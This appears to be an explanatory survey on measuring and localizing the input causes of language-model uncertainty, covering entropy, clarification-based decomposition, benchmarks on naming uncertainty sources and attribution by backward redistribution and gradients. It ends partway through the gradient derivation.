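# Can language models locate which part of an input causes their uncertainty?

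## What does it mean for part of an input to cause a model's uncertainty?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue the text a user supplies. Such models often respond fluently to questions they cannot answer reliably. Researchers in uncertainty quantification therefore try to measure how unsure a model is, so that people or other software can check an answer, discard it or ask for more information. Most of their methods produce a single number for the whole answer. That number can serve as a warning, but it doesn't show the user which part of the question to revise, as Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) point out in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*.

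Localization is the task of naming the part of an input that causes a model's uncertainty. The part may be a name, a phrase, a premise, or a fact that the user left out. Discussions of the task can easily confuse the phrase that a human reader finds unclear, the phrase that changes the model's uncertainty, and the phrase that the model mentions when asked why it is unsure. These can be three different phrases in the same question. Distinguishing them requires a measure of uncertainty and a definition of cause.

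### From next-token probabilities to entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the input and whatever it has written so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

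*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) identifies four places where uncertainty can enter this process: the input, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the token probabilities, and the decoding. Decoding can make a model's answers differ even when nothing in the question causes the difference. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on The Addams Family. With greedy decoding, the model consistently gave the right answer, John Astin, but with sampling it sometimes answered Ted Cassidy. Testing whether a word in the question causes uncertainty therefore requires holding the decoding settings constant.

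Predictive entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over the possible answers. For an input x and answers y it is

H(Y | x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. A model that puts all its probability on one answer has zero entropy. Two equally probable answers give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. Entropy has no direct link to truth. Gemma 3 27B, when Taparia and colleagues asked for Walter Matthau's first film, kept answering "The Gangster", although the correct answer is "The Kentuckian". A model that repeats one wrong answer in every sample has an entropy of zero, and there is then no measured uncertainty to trace back to the question.

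The formula gives misleading results when applied directly to strings of tokens, because one answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings with one meaning, and a model that divides its probability among them is uncertain only about phrasing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped answers that implied each other in the context of the question, and added up the probabilities within each group. They call the entropy over these groups semantic entropy. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can be used instead, with similar results.

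The grouping improves results in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ungrouped entropy 0.691. More recently, Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods and also found that those based on agreement among sampled answers generally performed better, though the ranking depended on the task.

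Someone still has to decide which answers mean the same thing. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The procedure put these in separate groups and so measured uncertainty where there was arguably none. Such errors matter more for localization, which compares the entropy of two versions of a question, because they can affect both measurements. Lee and colleagues therefore pool the answers to all versions and group them once, so that the same categories apply to every version.

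### A counterfactual definition of cause

A part of the input causes uncertainty to the extent that changing or clarifying it, with everything else held fixed, changes the entropy of the model's answers. This definition is counterfactual because it compares what the model does with what it would do given a different input. An experimenter can observe both by running the model on each input, but can usually observe only one with a person.

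Take an ambiguous surname, with invented figures. A user asks, "In which year did President Bush take office?" Half of the model's answers are 1989, the year for George H. W. Bush, and half are 2001, the year for his son George W. Bush. The entropy is

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit.

The user now writes "President George W. Bush" and changes nothing else. The model answers 2001 in 90% of samples and 1989 in 10%, and the entropy falls to

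−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits.

The unclear name thus accounts for 0.531 bits, slightly more than half of the total. The remaining 0.469 bits must come from something else, perhaps unreliable knowledge of the two men that leads the model to mix them up even when the name is complete. Comparisons like this are also used to split a model's total uncertainty into input-induced uncertainty, which a clearer or more complete input would remove, and a knowledge gap, which would remain.

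The result depends on how one changes the input. Deleting "Bush" would leave a question about any president, and the entropy would rise. Deletion therefore measures how much the word narrows down the answer, whereas clarification measures how much its vagueness spreads the answers out. A clarification must also leave the question intact. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) set two conditions: the clarified question must have exactly one correct answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" could refer to the 1967 film or the 2016 film. Naming the film meets both conditions. Asking instead who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film meets only the first. The model's answers might well converge, but only because it would be answering a different question.

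A single clarification can even raise the entropy. Suppose the model answers 2001 to the unclear question in 95% of samples, because the younger Bush appears more often in its training text. If the user then specifies the elder Bush, about whom the model has learned little, its answers may vary more. Lee and colleagues therefore average the change in entropy over the plausible clarifications of a phrase.

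Parts of an input can also cause uncertainty jointly. Suppose a question asks whether two switches are in the same position, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Learning one position leaves the answer at 50/50, but learning both determines it. Tested one at a time, each missing position accounts for 0 bits of uncertainty, but together they account for 1 bit. So changing one part while the rest stays fixed, though the natural place to start, can miss causes that work only in combination.

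### Unclear to people, uncertain for the model

On this definition, what causes uncertainty depends on the model. The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned about both films could give either answer. A model that has learned about only the later film may answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, in which case the ambiguous title causes it no uncertainty. Tang and colleagues call the range of correct answers to a question its world ambiguity, and the part of that range that a given model can produce its model ambiguity. On a collection of ambiguous trivia questions, they found that larger models tended to cover more of the correct answers, but even the strongest covered substantially fewer than existed. The phrases that human annotators mark as ambiguous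 are therefore an imperfect standard for judging a localization method.

A question can also score as ambiguous when its meaning is clear to a human reader. Taparia and colleagues took the question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" and had another model reword it five times without changing its meaning. They collected one answer to each version, with the model and the decoding held fixed, and computed the entropy over the groups of answers. The entropy was 0.72, even though the composer, country and exact date leave a human reader in little doubt about what the question means. Taparia and colleagues count such a score as input ambiguity and take a high value as a sign that the question may need clarifying. That reading seems doubtful here. Rewordings that preserve the meaning also preserve any ambiguity in it, so they most directly detect sensitivity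 to wording, and poor knowledge of the fact could easily produce the same pattern.

### What the cause can be

Ambiguous phrases are the most familiar possible cause of a model's uncertainty. Lee and colleagues describe a man in a suit who walks into "the bank", which may be a financial institution or the side of a river, and ask whether he went to make a deposit. Another possible cause is a missing fact. In an example from *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. Evidence can also conflict, as when a user pastes in two emails that give different dates for the same meeting and asks when it takes place. The input may also contain a false premise. No year correctly answers the question of when Albert Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, because he won only one.

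An unfamiliar name is a less obvious case. Farquhar and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B what the protein stard10 does. Its sampled answers variously described the protein as a regulator of a signalling pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, genetic recombination or fat metabolism. The name is clear, and rewording the question would not help. Substituting a well-known protein would probably make the answers more consistent, so the uncertainty can be located at the name even though the deficiency is in the model's knowledge.

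Li and colleagues divide answering into two stages, in which the model first interprets the question as a definite problem and then solves it. Ambiguity arises at the first stage, when the words fit several problems that each have an answer, as in the bank example. Underspecification arises at the second, when the problem is clear but lacks a value needed to solve it, as in the example of Janet's eggs. *LHAW* (2026), which deals with long tasks for AI agents, makes the same distinction, but *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) also applies "underspecified" to questions with ambiguous words and names. The narrower usage is more helpful here because localization means finding the words with several readings in an ambiguous question, but identifying what is missing in an underspecified one.

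A method can highlight an ambiguous phrase but not a missing fact, because the fact isn't in the text. In the Janet example, it might highlight "some eggs", which appears where a number should be, but a patient's description of a symptom may contain no trace of the test result a doctor would need. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about underspecified requests in general, and adds that users can rarely know what the model lacks. The counterfactual definition still applies, but the change is now an added statement. A method that only scores the existing words cannot identify what is missing.

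A missing fact does not always produce uncertainty, since a model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer with confidence. Huang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter model medical multiple-choice questions with most of the patient information withheld and no chance to ask for it. The model still answered 58% to 69% correctly, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% with full information. It was evidently making good guesses about details it did not have. If a model makes the same guess every time, its entropy will be low, and a search for the cause of its uncertainty will not find the missing fact.

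### Uncertain answers and the inputs behind them

Much of the work called localization locates uncertainty in a model's answer rather than in the question. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The date is wrong, since she won her first prize in 1903. A single uncertainty score for the sentence, 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, mixes the correct claims with the incorrect one. Scores for single tokens are hard to interpret because words like "was" and "a" get meaningless scores. *SpanUQ* therefore scores spans, which are runs of neighbouring words that each carry one unit of meaning. "Polish physicist" gets 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81.

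This is output localization. It shows a reader which claim to check, but not what in the input made the claim uncertain. In the President Bush example, it would flag the year in the answer, although the cause is the name in the question. An uncertain span in the answer may not correspond to anything in the question. For example, the model may not have learned the date. Lee and colleagues work with spans in the input instead. They define an ambiguous span as the smallest meaningful run of words that has several plausible interpretations.

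### Who or what does the locating

Whether language models can locate the causes of their uncertainty depends on what does the locating. An outside method alters the input, collects the model's answers and computes an attribution, which is a score for each part of the input. Lee and colleagues use a method of this type, in which one language model picks out the ambiguous spans, another writes possible clarifications, a third answers the resulting questions and a fourth groups the answers. The answering model does not need access to the scores, so the success of such a method shows that the cause can be found, but not whether the model itself can find it. Lee and colleagues' procedure also cannot score a span that the first model overlooks.

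A second possibility is a signal inside the model. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Researchers can train a small additional program, called a probe, to predict uncertainty from these numbers. Zhang and colleagues do this for spans of the answer. They sample many answers, measure how often each claim lacks support in the other samples, and then train the probe to predict that proportion from the hidden states of a single run. On five models, the probe's scores separated uncertain spans from certain ones well, at 0.908 to 0.944 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Hidden states therefore carry information about where an answer is uncertain, but this result doesn't show that they also contain information about which part of the question is responsible, or that the model uses it.

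The remaining method is to ask the model. Most research on such self-reports has studied how sure a model is, not what makes it unsure, and the results have been weak. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work published up to May 2025, describes models as tending to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words. It also cites evidence that these statements imitate how people write about certainty in the training text. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, a score based on the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true reached 0.698, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, so the spread of the answers held information that the model's judgement did not fully reflect. However, that judgement seemed to improve with model size, and results for models from 2023 are a poor guide to those from 2026.

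However the part is identified, it may not be the real cause. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution or explanation matches what drives the model, as opposed to what sounds plausible. (Tang and colleagues use the same word for a different condition, that a clarification must preserve the original question.) Suppose the model with the 50/50 split is asked why it is unsure, and it generates the explanation that "take office" could refer to the election or the inauguration. This is plausible, but if the user then writes "was inaugurated" instead and the answers remain evenly divided between 1989 and 2001, the explanation was not faithful. Tests of faithfulness build on this comparison, and they must account for the possibility that the test itself may affect the model in ways unrelated to the part in question.

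## Can a model tell an unclear question from a gap in its own knowledge?

A model may be unsure of an answer even when the question is clear, as in the example of the protein stard10. A method that scores the words of the question will still give one of them the highest score, and a user who trusts the score may revise a phrase that didn't cause the uncertainty. It therefore makes sense to check whether the question is unclear before looking for the phrase responsible. The fixes also differ, since the user can reword an unclear question or add a missing detail, but a knowledge gap calls for a web search, a calculator or a stronger model.

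Statisticians similarly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data or the question and no amount of training would remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned. Many studies of language models borrow these terms, although researchers disagree about whether they fit.

### Splitting the entropy with clarifications

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts an older technique, the deep ensemble, in which several versions of a model answer the same input and disagreement among them indicates a knowledge gap. Training several versions of a large language model is usually too expensive, so Hou and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the input instead.

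The procedure starts with a language model that writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is "'This country' refers to the US." The answering model then receives the question with each clarification attached in turn, and the experimenter samples its answers and groups them by meaning. Finally, the experimenter pools the answers, weighting each clarification by its probability. The entropy of the pooled answers splits exactly into two terms:

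H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)],

where X is the question, C the clarification and Y the answer. I(Y; C | X) is the mutual information between answer and clarification, meaning the average amount by which learning the clarification reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is large when different clarifications lead to different answers, and Hou and colleagues take it as the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The other term is the average entropy that remains after clarification.

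The question "In which year did President Bush take office?" could refer to either Bush, and this example, again with invented figures, treats the two readings as equally likely. If the question is clarified to mean the elder Bush, the model answers 1989 in 70% of samples and 2001 in 30%, an entropy of 0.881 bits. If it is clarified to mean the younger, the model answers 2001 in 90% and 1989 in 10%, an entropy of 0.469 bits. The average entropy after clarification is 0.675 bits. When the answers are pooled, 40% are 1989 and 60% are 2001, for a total entropy of 0.971 bits. The difference, 0.296 bits, is the mutual information, so ambiguity accounts for about 30% of the total entropy.

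Suppose instead that the question names a minor official and is clear, but the model assigns probabilities of 40% and 60% to two years whatever clarification it receives. The total uncertainty is again 0.971 bits, but the mutual information is zero. The total alone would not distinguish the two cases.

The total in this formula is the entropy of the pooled answers, which can differ from the entropy of the model's answers to the original question. A model that always answers 2001 to the unclear Bush question shows no uncertainty, yet the method would still give 0.296 bits of ambiguity. The method measures how much the answer depends on the reading, whether or not the model is uncertain which reading to use. Hou and colleagues treat the remaining term as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty only on the assumption that ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge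 that this departs from the traditional definition.

They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of search queries that annotators had labelled as ambiguous or clear. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the mutual information separated the two groups with a score of 0.717, where 0.5 is again chance. Semantic entropy, which doesn't separate the sources of uncertainty, scored 0.549, and asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous scored 0.550. With the annotators' own clarifications, the mutual information score rose to 0.898. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in thinking of the right clarifications, which is unsurprising because the ambiguities in AmbigQA often become apparent only after a reader consults Wikipedia.

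Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, object to having a language model rewrite the question. The model must interpret an ambiguous question to rewrite it, and the new version may carry only one reading, which removes the ambiguity before it can be measured. They instead make small mechanical edits, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym or expanding "who's" to "who is", and measure how much the answers disagree. Across four datasets of text and image questions, their two detectors averaged 0.613 to 0.641, depending on the model, compared with 0.488 to 0.575 for asking the model directly. These scores are better but still not far above chance, and edits that preserve the meaning can also change the answers because the model's knowledge is shaky. The objection applies more strongly to paraphrases than to clarifications, which are each supposed to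 settle on one reading. The greater risk with clarifications is that the set leaves a reading out.

A gap in a model's knowledge can keep it from noticing an ambiguity, as with the two *Jungle Book* films. In their CircleClar procedure, Tang and colleagues ask the model to list every plausible answer to a question, write a clarified question for each one, and then answer each clarified question several times. An answer counts only if the model reliably repeats it. Tang and colleagues use the number of answers that count to decide whether the model should answer, ask for clarification or abstain.

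### Disputes over the two-way split

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the aleatoric/epistemic distinction breaks down in conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The conversation so far doesn't settle the answer, so the uncertainty seems irreducible and therefore aleatoric. But a chatbot can reduce the same uncertainty by asking which country the user means, which makes it epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on earlier engineering work that concluded that calling an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic merely expresses whether the modeller intends to reduce it.

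They also find that the standard definitions contradict each other in very simple cases. For example, training might leave a learner with just two hypotheses about a yes/no question, one that the answer is certainly yes and one that it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many remain. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, mostly outside language modelling, in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

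These arguments weaken the labels more than they weaken experiments with clarifications. An experimenter can measure how much entropy a clarification removes without claiming that the entropy was irreducible. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful if authors define them precisely. A more practical problem is that these experiments group together all the uncertainty a clarification does not remove, including randomness in how the model picks its words. Ou and colleagues call for a finer division that traces uncertainty to specific parts of the generation process.

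Taparia and colleagues split uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. They measure each source by varying one stage, holding the others fixed, and computing the semantic entropy of the resulting answers. They vary the input by paraphrasing it, as with the Lloyd Webber question. They vary the model's knowledge by using five versions of the model, each with a small set of additional parameters trained from a different random starting point. They vary decoding by sampling five answers from the same model to the same question. The three scores do not add up to a total because the sources interact. For example, an ambiguous question can also make sampling more variable.

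Taparia and colleagues tested how well each score predicted wrong answers. On trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, the input score reached 0.761, the decoding score 0.636, and the knowledge score 0.498, which is no better than chance. The knowledge score was also near chance for Llama 3 8B, at 0.499, even though missing knowledge should matter a great deal in trivia. A likely reason is that five lightly modified copies of one model share most of its gaps and so make the same mistakes. On grade-school mathematics problems, the best of the three scores reached only 0.598. The test is also indirect, because a score can predict that an answer is wrong without showing why.

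### Requiring the model to name the source

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, directly tested whether models can identify the source of their uncertainty. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, contains over 3,500 questions from six datasets, some answerable and some not. A model must reason step by step, then either answer the question or label it. "Data Uncertain" means the question is ambiguous or incomplete, and "Model Uncertain" means the question is sound but the model cannot answer it. For each model, the questions that belong under "Model Uncertain" are the answerable ones it fails to answer correctly.

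Ren and colleagues scored 18 models on each label with F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model both uses the label correctly and catches most of the cases where it applies. Most models were better at recognizing faulty questions (the data label) than their own limits (the model label). On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for the data label and 29.0 for the model label, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0.

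Reasoning versions of models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering, often did worse. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B on mathematics, the reasoning version was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (80.0% compared with 78.9%) but scored 0.0 on the "Model Uncertain" label, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning gives models a strong expectation that a solution exists. The effect depends on the task. All five Qwen3 models tested in both forms had a lower average score on mathematics in their reasoning form, but four had a higher average score on knowledge questions. The "Model Uncertain" score also counts a confident wrong answer as a miss, so a zero does not mean that the model always attributed its failures to the question.

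Models made mistakes in both directions. One question was which joke someone removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that could not give it often called the question vague or unverifiable. When a word problem about making chocolates left out a necessary quantity, models often introduced a variable for it and then reported that they could not work it out.

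Training can reduce these errors. Ren and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems to make them either incomplete or extremely difficult, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and correct labels. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, the score for the model label rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on mathematics and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge questions, which were not part of the training.

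*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds another possible source of uncertainty. Its 650-case benchmark, ConfuseBench, is for models that receive documents along with a question. The model must decide whether it lacks a document, lacks the ability to reason to the answer, or faces an ambiguous question. When asked directly, six models identified the source correctly in 41% to 55% of cases. Always choosing "ambiguous" would be correct in 38%.

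Some of the models came close to calling every case ambiguous. Llama 3 70B recognized 97% of the ambiguous cases but only 2% of the cases where it lacked the ability to answer. For GPT-4o, the figures were 76% and 20%. Irrelevant documents contributed to this bias. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, and the only document describes classes in London. A model may then ask whether the user meant London, when it should look for another document.

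Liu and colleagues got better results by having the model write a follow-up question first and then examining that question. If an answer to the follow-up would also answer the original, the model has only rephrased the problem, which suggests a lack of ability. Otherwise, the model is given a made-up answer to its follow-up and has to supply a different one. If the follow-up is "Which city are you referring to?" and the made-up answer is "New York", the model can easily offer "London", so the user has to settle the matter. If the follow-up is a factual question the model can't answer, it tends to repeat the made-up answer, which suggests that it needs a document. This procedure raised GPT-4o's accuracy in identifying the source of uncertainty from 49% to 61%, and the other five models also improved.

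Asking for separate estimates may also help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), agents reported their confidence in the next action separately from their uncertainty about the user's request. Half of the tasks lacked necessary details. On simulated household tasks, the F1 score for asking when a detail was missing, averaged over five models, was 73% higher with these two scores than with a single confidence score. The agents with two scores also had to ask whenever their uncertainty about the request passed a threshold, which may explain part of the gain.

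*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification unprompted.

### Inferring the source from the answers

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He et al., 2025) uses a second model to diagnose why the first is uncertain. Nan, He and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, kept the questions whose answers had high entropy, and asked OpenAI's o1-mini whether the disagreement came from ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model sometimes named Robert Borden and said that he served until July, and sometimes named Arthur Meighen and said that he took office in July. These answers agree on the facts and differ only in how they interpret "in 1920", so the disagreement comes from ambiguity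 in the question.

Nan and colleagues had no correct labels to check the diagnoses against, so they clarified every question and measured the entropy again. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, entropy fell by 37.1% where the diagnosis was ambiguity, 24.3% where it was a knowledge gap, and 28.1% where it was both. This ranking is as expected, and it was the same for GPT-3.5 and on a second dataset, but the differences are modest. If the diagnoses were accurate, clarification should reduce entropy only a little where the problem is a knowledge gap. The rewording may also have supplied useful information. Some of the fall is probably a statistical artefact, because questions selected for high entropy in one set of ten samples tend to have lower entropy in the next.

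The second model could also name the missing knowledge. In a separate test on difficult physics questions, Nan and colleagues searched the web for the concept it named and added the resulting passage to the question. GPT-4o's accuracy on its high-entropy questions rose from 30% to 72%. The diagnosis was evidently useful, although a web passage can contain more than the named concept.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) works around the lack of labels by building the source of uncertainty into the question. Its dataset has 539 sets of three related questions, all checked by human annotators. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another has more than one correct answer, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is too vague to answer without clarification. The study applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models and scored how well each measure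 ranked good responses above bad ones, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. For vague questions, only a request for clarification counted as good.

Every measure did best on average when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. The best one scored 0.644 on single-answer questions, 0.392 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.427 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions.

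The reasons for the decline differ between measures. When a question has several valid answers, uncertainty scores are too high. A model that knows N correct answers and assigns them equal probability gives each 1/N, so a probability-based measure assigns each an uncertainty of log N, or 2 bits for four answers. Measures based on agreement among samples count different correct answers as disagreement, and measures that combine probability with agreement have both weaknesses. Confidence stated in words showed the largest average decline, from 0.611 to 0.262, though the result varied greatly between models.

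Uncertainty scores are too low for vague questions, and were lower than for questions the models got wrong. The models almost never asked for clarification. They usually gave answers based on the same interpretation each time, which produced high probabilities and consistent samples. Stated confidence was the best measure for two of the models, which suggests that some models can detect vagueness that their answers do not show. A smaller test with the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same general decline.

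Questions with several valid answers also expose a weakness in clarification ensembling. The request to name a faction is clear, but a model that has learned both will divide its answers between them. If the clarifications leave the request unchanged, the method wrongly counts the resulting entropy as part of the remainder, where it looks like a knowledge gap. If a clarification specifies the royalist faction, the method wrongly counts the entropy as ambiguity. Separating the sources of uncertainty still has practical value. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity to uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model and dataset it tested.

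### From the kind of cause to its place

A model can correctly diagnose why it is uncertain without locating the cause in the input. For example, "Who is the president of this country?" leaves both the country and the date open, and clarifications that settle both at once give only a combined measure of the uncertainty they cause. Hou and colleagues can narrow the search somewhat by clarifying only the instructions or only the question, which shows how much each contributes. The follow-up questions in ConfuseBench come closer to locating the cause, since "Which city?" points to "my city" in the user's request, but the classification score measures only whether the model identified the right kind of cause. Even with the right diagnosis, we would still need to find out how much each phrase contributes to the ambiguity, or which name or term in the question the model failed to recognize.

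## How can uncertainty in an answer be traced back to words in the input?

A language model turns its input into an answer through a long series of arithmetic steps. One way to find the words that made the answer uncertain is to measure the uncertainty at the output and work backwards through those steps to the input, giving each earlier number a share of the uncertainty based on how much it contributed. Unlike clarification methods, this doesn't require anyone to think of the possible readings in advance.

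### An early attempt with a small parser

Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, applied this idea in full to semantic parsers, which translate ordinary language into computer commands. They hoped that a parser could then ask the user to check the doubtful part of a request before running anything. They used IFTTT, a dataset of requests for simple automations (such as turning a phone to full volume at 7am on weekdays), and DJANGO, which pairs lines of Python code with English descriptions. Their parser, far smaller than today's language models, used one network to read the request and another to write the command token by token.

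Dong and colleagues measured uncertainty with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. Engineers normally use dropout during training to keep a network from memorizing its examples. Dong and colleagues used it after training, running each request 30 times with about a tenth of the values in several layers set to zero. They took the variance of each output token's probability across the runs as that token's uncertainty. For example, a token whose probability is always 0.9 has a variance of zero, while one whose probability is 0.2 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half has a variance of 0.09.

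The procedure then passes these scores backwards. Each neuron, meaning one of the numbers that the network computes, divides its score among the neurons that fed into it. Suppose a neuron with a score of 0.08 is the sum of two inputs, which are 3 and −1 after multiplication by their weights. Ignoring the signs, the inputs contributed three quarters and one quarter, so they receive 0.06 and 0.02. In general, input k receives the fraction

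|w_k x_k| / Σ_j |w_j x_j|,

where x is an input's value and w its weight. These fractions sum to one, so the total score stays the same at every step. A neuron that fed into several others adds up what it receives from each. Finally, the procedure adds up the scores of all the numbers that represent a given word and rescales the totals so that they sum to one over the request.

The rules are approximations that leave out the network's nonlinear functions and constant terms. Multiplication needs a special case, in which the shares depend on logarithms so that 1/3 and 3 count equally towards their product. Because the rules ignore signs, every word receives a positive share or none, so they can't show that a word made the output more certain.

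Dong and colleagues compared this procedure with a simpler one based on attention. While writing each output token, their parser gave every input word a weight, with the weights summing to one, that determined how much it drew on that word. The simpler method multiplies each output token's uncertainty by these weights and adds up the results for each input word. For example, suppose a command has two tokens with uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.02, and the request has two words. The attention weights on the two words are (0.7, 0.3) for the uncertain token and (0.2, 0.8) for the other. The words then receive

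0.7 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.060,

0.3 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.040.

Dividing by the total of 0.100 gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The opening word has the larger share because the parser relied on it for the more uncertain token.

### Testing without a correct answer

To compare the two methods, Dong and colleagues needed to know which words had caused the uncertainty. They pointed out that nobody knows this in advance and that it may depend on the network's design and parameters.

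They therefore built a proxy for the ground truth. They added random noise to the numbers representing one input word at a time and measured how much the probability of the command varied, assuming that noise would affect it only when added to words the parser was uncertain about. They then counted how many of a method's highest-scoring words were also among the highest-scoring in this test.

| Dataset | Words compared | Backward redistribution | Attention |
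|---|---|---|---|
| IFTTT | top 2 | 0.608 | 0.525 |
| IFTTT | top 4 | 0.791 | 0.737 |
| DJANGO | top 2 | 0.770 | 0.637 |
| DJANGO | top 4 | 0.788 | 0.684 |

Redistribution did better in every comparison. Dong and colleagues say this is because attention often links an output token to the wrong word, while redistribution follows all the information that flows through the network. The top-4 figures are inflated because many requests are short. "Post calendar event to facebook" has five words, so two random choices of four words overlap by 80% on average, compared with 40% for two random choices of two words.

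The assumption behind the stand-in is also questionable. Adding noise to "7am" would probably change the command even if the parser understood the time perfectly, because the command depends on it. The noise test therefore partly measures how important a word is. Most methods that disturb the input have this problem.

Dong and colleagues class variance under dropout as model uncertainty, which is closer to a knowledge gap than to ambiguity in the input. They use other measures for ambiguous requests such as "the flight is at 9 o'clock", which could mean morning or evening. A word that the method scores highly might therefore be one that the parser had rarely encountered, not one with two readings. The distinction made little practical difference in their data, since variance under dropout and the entropy of the output were strongly correlated, at 0.78 on IFTTT and 0.89 on DJANGO.

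### Why a plain gradient can fail

A more common way to work backwards is to compute a gradient, which measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients efficiently. Here, one can take the gradient of the entropy with respect to each input word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word before the model's first layer. A large gradient would suggest that the word strongly affects the uncertainty.

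The difficulty lies in the last step of the model's computation. The model gives each possible next token j a score z_j, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Raising one logit increases the probability of its own token and reduces the others:

∂p_i/∂z_j = p_i(1[i = j] − p_j),

where 1[i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. The entropy is H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i, so

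∂H/∂z_j = −Σ_i (log p_i + 1) p_i(1[i = j] − p_j)

= −p_j(log p_j + 1) + p_j Σ_i p_i(log p_i + 1)

= −p_j(log p_j + 1) + p_j(1 − H)

= −p_j(log p_j + H).

The same derivation appears in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning. *STARE* (2026) gives the result in a form that is easier to interpret, p_j(s_j − H), where s_j = −log p_j is the token's surprisal and H is the entropy, or average surprisal. Raising a token's logit therefore increases the entropy if the token is more surprising than average and reduces it if the token is less surprising than average.

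If K tokens are equally probable, each has p_j = 1/K, so log p_j = −log K and H = log K. The two terms cancel, and the gradient is zero for every token. This is because a uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, and the gradient at a maximum is zero.

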